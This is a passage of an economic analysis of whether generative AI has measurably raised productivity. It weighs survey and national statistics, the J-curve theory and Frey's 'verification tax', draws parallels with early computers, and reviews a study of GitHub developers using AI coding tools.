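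Later figures weakened the case. GDP grew only 1.4% in that quarter, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. BLS estimates that output per hour grew 2.1% in 2025 on a yearly average basis, or 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Brynjolfsson had said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend. Since then, output per hour has grown about 2.2% to 2.4% year over year, close to the 2025 rate.

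Output can also grow faster than employment for reasons unrelated to AI. The Economist notes that the gap between the two growth rates has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, and that tighter immigration policy has recently removed many workers from low-productivity jobs. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 of output an hour and ten produce $50, for an average of $95. If five of the ten leave, the average rises 2.5%, to about $97.40, even though no remaining worker produces more.

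Some other economists are as hopeful as Brynjolfsson. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* described a productivity revival that would rival that of 1997–2005 if it continued, and found one in manufacturing too. But by the third quarter, manufacturing output per hour was 0.1% lower than a year earlier. Hazan's *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (2026) cites research by Bontadini, Corrado and others that attributes half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI. But that research uses growth accounting, which, as with computers, would credit AI with growth even if firms had gained nothing from it.

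Other Federal Reserve researchers mostly think the gains are still to come. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study* that economists at the St. Louis Fed searched about 490,000 transcripts of calls in which company executives discuss results with investors. By the end of 2025, AI came up in about 15% of the executives' comments on productivity, compared with almost none before ChatGPT. About 95% of those AI comments were about expected future gains. Executives have reason to sound optimistic to investors, so they would probably have mentioned current gains more often if they had seen them. The Kansas City Fed found that a few industries accounted for most of the recent pickup, which it called "not yet broad-based".

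Serdar Ozkan, one of the St. Louis economists, suggests that real gains may be invisible because AI makes whatever it produces cheaper. This is only partly right, because lower prices hide a gain only if the official price index misses the change. Suppose an agency uses AI to make twice as many advertisements and sells them at half the price. Its revenue stays the same, but measured output doubles if the index records the fall in price. It is quite possible that the index would miss it for advertisements, since no two are alike.

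### The survey of 6,000 executives

The best-known evidence that firms have gained little is a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026. Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues used answers from about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effect on productivity over the previous three years, defined as the volume of sales per employee. Hazan reports that more than 80% saw no change, while Rogelberg and The Economist put the share closer to 90%.

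The executives' answers are good evidence that AI hasn't transformed most firms, but they can't rule out a modest gain. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and 40 of them use AI and save 5% of their time. Even if they spend all of that time producing more, the firm's output rises by only 2%. Gaining or losing one large customer can change sales by more than that, and an executive would have to guess what sales would have been without AI.

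The definition also leaves out several kinds of gain. If staff finish earlier and go home, output per hour rises but sales per employee don't. If a firm replaces an outside translation agency with AI, its costs fall but its sales per employee stay the same. The answers also don't measure quality or show how much time staff spend checking AI output. The share of firms that report no gain doesn't show the average gain either. If 85% of firms gained nothing and 15% gained 5%, the average gain would still be 0.75%.

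The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Most of them could miss a gain that small.

### How many firms and workers use AI

In the executive survey, 71% of firms used AI in early 2026, up from 61% a year earlier. According to the Census Bureau, about a quarter of US businesses use AI, although Fortune reported that the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In surveys of workers, around 40% use it.

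Much of the difference is probably due to firm size. Most businesses are small, and small firms adopt AI less often. Hazan reports that 52% of large firms in Europe use it, compared with 17% of small ones. A bank with 50,000 staff counts as one business in the share of businesses that use AI, but its staff have a large effect on the share of workers who do. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing.

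Few people use AI intensively. The Economist cites estimates that about 13% of working-age adults use it every day, and that it was involved in 5.7% of all working hours in mid-2025.

### Building AI and using it

Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to run AI models. Building them raises GDP at the time, whether or not the computers later prove very useful. Using AI raises productivity only if firms produce more or better output with the same hours of work.

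Data-centre construction adds less to GDP than companies spend on it, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that pays for imported equipment, American output rises by $30 million. The treatment of imports probably explains much of the disagreement about how much AI investment added to growth in 2025. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of the year, The Economist reports. But Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Hazan.

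In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%, since households spend more as their wealth rises. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

A 0.3% gain in output is about as much as output per hour normally grows in seven weeks, and the effect on productivity is smaller than that because construction also takes working hours. Once a data centre is running, it raises labour productivity through capital deepening, but TFP rises only if the computers turn out to be worth more than they cost. This is one reason to expect labour productivity to improve before TFP.

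### How large a gain could the statistics show?

The expected gain depends on three numbers:

gain in output per hour ≈ share of workers using AI × share of hours each saves × share of saved time that becomes extra output

Suppose 40% of workers each save 5% of their hours, which is close to what the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming finds. If half of the saved time goes into extra work, output rises by 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 1%, or about a third of a percentage point a year over three years.

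To be visible, the gain has to stand out from the normal ups and downs. Suppose growth usually varies by about one point around its trend from year to year. The average over several years is steadier, and a rise in the trend becomes distinguishable from chance after roughly

years needed = (2 ÷ extra growth in points a year)²

The table applies this to different assumptions. It spreads each gain over three years to get the extra growth, then calculates how long growth would have to continue at that pace to show up in the statistics.

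| Workers using AI | Hours each saves | Saved time that becomes output | Total gain | Extra growth a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | All | 2% | 0.67 points | 9 |
| 40% | 5% | Half | 1% | 0.33 points | 36 |
| 40% | 5% | A quarter | 0.5% | 0.17 points | 144 |
| 80% | 15% | Half | 6% | 2 points | 1 |

The waiting times are, if anything, too short, because growth since 2021 has varied by more than a percentage point and the formula assumes that the old trend is known exactly and that nothing else changes. Even so, if AI had been adding two points a year, the effect would probably be obvious by now. A gain of a third of a point is about as large as the December revision to a single year's growth, and Acemoglu's forecast is far smaller. The current figures are therefore strong evidence against a very large effect so far, but almost no evidence against a modest one.

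The Economist made a similar calculation in February 2026. The share of working hours involving generative AI had risen by 1.6 percentage points, and studies found that it made people 15% to 30% more productive. Together, these figures imply an extra 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of growth over the past year. The Economist called this estimate almost certainly too high, because workers don't put all the saved time to good use and some AI output needs editing or checking.

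### No official series for checking

No official series measures the time people spend checking AI output. To estimate hours worked, BLS starts with a monthly survey of employers, which records jobs and hours paid. It subtracts paid leave, adds an estimate of unpaid overtime, and uses a household survey for the self-employed. None of these sources records what people do during those hours.

Economists can't tell from the national figures alone whether workers spend the time AI saves on checking or on something else. If AI saves 2% of all hours and workers spend half of that time checking one another's drafts, output per hour rises by about 1%, the same as if they had spent that half on longer breaks.

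The available estimates of checking time come from private surveys. Hazan cites a 2026 study by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. The study found that reviewing, correcting and verifying AI output takes up 37% to 40% of the time AI saves. That would reduce a 2% saving to about 1.2%. But workers who report how much time AI saves them have probably already allowed for some checking, so applying the Workday figure to their answers would count some of that time twice.

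## Is the computer age a good precedent for generative AI?

The national figures can't yet show whether AI has modestly changed productivity, so economists also argue from the history of computers. Some think AI will follow the same path and raise productivity after a delay. Frey thinks it will do worse than computers because people have to check what it produces. Andrew McAfee, who wrote *Race Against the Machine* with Brynjolfsson, thinks its benefits will arrive faster.

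### Gains after a delay

Chad Syverson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, applied it to AI in a 2026 article. He argues that companies have to train workers and reorganize their work before they can benefit from AI. With earlier technologies, these changes may have made productivity look lower than it was for well over a decade. Slow growth today therefore doesn't prove that AI is failing.

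But it doesn't prove that AI is succeeding either. If the dip can last more than ten years, almost any figures from the 2020s would fit the theory. Syverson accepts that it is too early to know where the United States is on the curve. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, so AI probably didn't start the improvement. Sectors that use more AI have contributed more to the pickup, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail, which uses little AI, did unusually well, and leaving it out more than doubles the correlation.

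Data on individual firms give the theory more support. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. The AI they studied predated ChatGPT and included machine vision, which can spot faulty products. In 2021, plants that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP) than similar plants. A second method, meant to remove the effect of better-run plants choosing AI, gave a loss of about 44%. The researchers think this larger figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having staff with the right skills.

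Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was linked to abandoning management practices that had worked well. Plants also built up stocks of unfinished goods, so the dip was partly real disruption and not only poor measurement. The data end in 2022 and don't include the year each plant adopted AI, so they can't show how long the dip lasts.

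*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills. It finds that this investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. According to Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, firms whose AI share rose one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more total factor productivity growth between 2018 and 2024, or a little over one point a year.

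Babina and colleagues trace the gains to "organization capital", a firm's lasting knowledge of how to produce things efficiently. By their measure, 58% of AI jobs help build it, compared with 31% of other jobs. This is what we would expect from the J-curve. But AI also became much better during those years, which could explain why the gains appeared only recently.

### Frey's verification tax

In an April 2026 article for Project Syndicate, reprinted by Social Europe, Frey starts by noting that computers automated calculation and access to knowledge. A researcher could find a source online instead of waiting for it in the post, and the source was the same either way. The main risk was human error.

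Generative AI produces the essay, program or legal motion itself, and whoever is responsible for the result has to check it (the "verification tax"). Frey therefore expects gains in standardised work that is easy to evaluate, such as customer support, and much smaller gains where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

Frey concludes that the United States would be fortunate if AI matched the computer boom. According to Hazan, Frey also considers the J-curve an incomplete explanation. The computer boom lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States. Frey blames both slow adjustment and institutions, such as regulation and the incentives of academic publishing.

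Some of Frey's evidence is weaker than it looks. He attributes the slowdown in METR's trial largely to time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. But reviewing can't explain the whole slowdown, and the developers who returned for METR's second trial were probably faster with AI.

### Did early computers need checking?

Early computers needed a great deal of checking, especially of the input data. Operators typed the data onto punched cards, then typed it again on an IBM machine called a verifier, which compared the second typing with the holes in the card. In an email on the Computer History Museum's website, a former user recalls that this "doubled the price and the amount of work". Ideally a different person did the retyping, because they were less likely to repeat the first operator's mistakes. AI reviewers have a similar weakness if they share the writer's blind spots.

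Users often didn't check the output at all. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (1976) that federal computers issued more than 1.7 billion payments, bills, orders and other actions a year that nobody reviewed, including at least $26 billion in payments. Internal audits at some agencies found overpayments and needless costs of tens of millions of dollars.

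In a sample of 128 systems, GAO (1977) found that no one reviewed any of the output from 27% of them, and that the computers' decisions were often wrong. GAO's *What the Federal Government Is Doing About Auditing Computers* (1977) attributes the errors to poor data, poor programs and a lack of reviews. So government agencies relied on output that could be wrong, like the analyst who sends out the unread brief.

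Older software made a different kind of error, however. A payroll program that miscalculates overtime makes the same mistake for every worker in the same position until someone corrects it. If testing the overtime rule takes 50 hours, the test covers 10,000 cheques a month for as long as the program stays the same. An AI model that drafts 10,000 letters a month may write thousands correctly and then invent a fact in the next. Reading each letter for five minutes would take 833 hours a month. The firm could audit a sample to estimate how often the model errs, but it wouldn't know which of the other letters were wrong.

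Frey is therefore right that AI creates a recurring cost of checking that calculation by computer mostly did not. Punched cards are the closer parallel, because an operator could make a new mistake on any card. Customers who wanted reliable data paid to have it typed a second time to check it, and computers spread anyway.

### Building checks as reorganisation

Computers also forced organisations to reorganise their checking along with the rest of their work. By law, the officials who approved federal payments had to make sure that each one was legal and correct, which they had done by examining the documents behind it. GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977) found that this was often impossible once computers handled the payments, and that better guidelines for checking could save millions. Another report, GAO (1977), urged internal auditors to review the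 design and reliability of the computer systems themselves. None of these reports shows that poor checking delayed the gains from computers.

Frey's remedy for the verification tax is similar. He wants "verification infrastructure", such as records of where a claim came from, audit trails and clear standards of due diligence. For example, a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. Frey thinks that AI's potential will remain limited until regulators, insurers, courts and professions catch up, and this predicted delay brings his view close to the J-curve. In an interview with Farsight, Catalini also describes an economy that benefits fully from AI as "a verification infrastructure project".

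*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve, because firms have adopted the tools but lag behind in specifying work, verifying it and governing the use of AI. This diagnosis fits the paper's own recommendation that programmers work from careful specifications. It is an interpretation and does not measure how far firms have progressed.

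The two views differ on whether firms spend time on checking once or for every output. For example, AI might save a firm 30 minutes on each of the 12,000 reports it writes a year, but a person would then need 25 minutes to check each one. In the first year, the firm could spend 3,000 hours building automatic tests and links to sources, which would cut checking to five minutes per report from the second year.

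| Year | Time saved if people check every report | Time saved if the firm builds the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | −2,000 hours |
| 2 | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |

The middle column shows Frey's verification tax, and the last shows a J-curve. Which of the two a firm faces depends on whether it can turn its checks into tests. A bank may be able to do this for figures that must match its accounts, but nobody can write a test that shows whether a ten-year strategy is sound. A firm may have to rebuild some of its tests when the AI model changes, which would turn part of the one-off cost back into a recurring one.

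Some of Frey's infrastructure doesn't make checking cheaper. The Texas judge's rule, like New York's model rule, requires a lawyer to check AI-drafted text however reliable the tool is. Such rules may prevent errors, but they also keep the cost of checking from falling. Liability and insurance, by contrast, give firms a reason to find cheaper ways to check. For example, an insurer could charge less to a firm with good tests.

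### Faster gains than from computers

McAfee argued for faster gains in a 2024 report for Google, on the grounds that generative AI is easier to get and use than earlier general-purpose technologies (Stackpole summarises the report for MIT Sloan). Google's *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI* quotes an estimate that nearly 80% of American jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks done twice as fast. In early 2026, McAfee wrote in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that the gains had probably begun. He, Brynjolfsson and the economist Daniel Rock co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

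A firm can start using AI quickly. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that, unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm had added little capital and was mostly renting AI. Renting removes one cause of the delay with electricity, when factory owners waited for their old buildings to wear out. But firms that rent AI still have to redesign their work, just as factory owners who bought electric motors still had to redesign their factories.

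Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, told Lichtenberg that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. He said a lag of only three to five years for AI "would be a huge change". Even McAfee's article contains some support for a longer lag. Rock told McAfee that the AI in today's productivity figures is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too young to appear in them. If so, machine learning took about a decade to show up in the figures.

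McAfee's article also discusses a bet between Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, who doubted the gains from computers. Brynjolfsson wins if US output per hour grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. It has grown by about 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, so he would win even if growth averaged about 0.8% for the rest of the decade. Because this faster growth began before AI investment was large, a win would be weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity.

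Another argument for faster gains is that firms are waiting for better models, not for reorganisation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities," meaning that people blame slow adoption when the models can't yet do enough. A firm doesn't have to reorganise before a capable new employee becomes useful, and perhaps it wouldn't have to for a capable enough AI. Better models make fewer mistakes and can check some of their own work, so on this view the verification tax would shrink as well.

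### How to tell the views apart

All three views can explain small gains so far, but they predict different patterns from here.

| View | Where gains should be largest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains after a delay | Firms that adopted AI first and reorganised, even if others now use the same model | New users gain as much as experienced ones |
| Verification tax | Work that people or computers can check quickly | Large gains in work that is hard to check, with no more errors |
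| Faster gains from better AI | Users of the newest models, whenever they started | Better models bring no larger gains |

The best test so far comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

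Demirer and colleagues then looked at developers who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off while the underlying Anthropic model changed little, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced it. Developers who adopted GitHub Copilot in 2022, when its model stayed the same for months, had no such rise. This suggests that the gains grew mainly because the models improved, rather than because developers became more experienced. But the evidence covers individuals over about thirty weeks, and a company might need years to reorganise.

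The developers chose when to adopt AI, and people may take up a new tool just as they become busier. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for Docker, a programming tool without AI. Commits rose by about 23% with Docker, compared with 109% for the AI agents that work alongside the developer, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of the gain.

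Far less of the extra code reached users. Commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions that a project publishes, rose by 30%. The number of new apps grew at least modestly in most of four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the human work that follows coding, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort, close to the 0.2 that Jones uses for weak links.

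This supports Frey's view that the bottleneck moves from producing to approving. But the estimate covers all the later human work, such as deciding what to build and when to publish it, and doesn't separate checking from the rest. Projects that publish monthly may also put more changes into each version, which a count of releases would miss. Releases rose by about 10% with the early completion tools and by a further 20% with agents, so better AI has also increased finished output, though by much less than it increased code.

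Outside software, the trials mostly fit the verification tax, since people gained most where they could quickly see whether the output was right. But the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* reported the largest gains in finance and high-skill services, where much of the work is hard to check. These firms may have more tasks that suit AI, and an executive may not know how many errors got through. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that the executives' estimates were also larger than the gains the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The researchers think the output has yet to arrive, as the J-curve would predict, but the executives may equally have overestimated the gains, as METR's developers did.

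The evidence that gains grow with years since adoption is the hardest to interpret. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a J-curve among large American companies outside the technology sector, but the curve relates profit margins to how much AI a firm uses, not how long the firm has used it. Firms may also adopt more AI because they expect to gain more from it, a possibility acknowledged in the paper. McElheran and colleagues studied AI from before ChatGPT, and in Babina and colleagues' data, firms gained experience while the technology improved. To separate the effects of experience and better technology, researchers would need to compare firms that adopted AI in different years but now use the same model, which none of these studies does.
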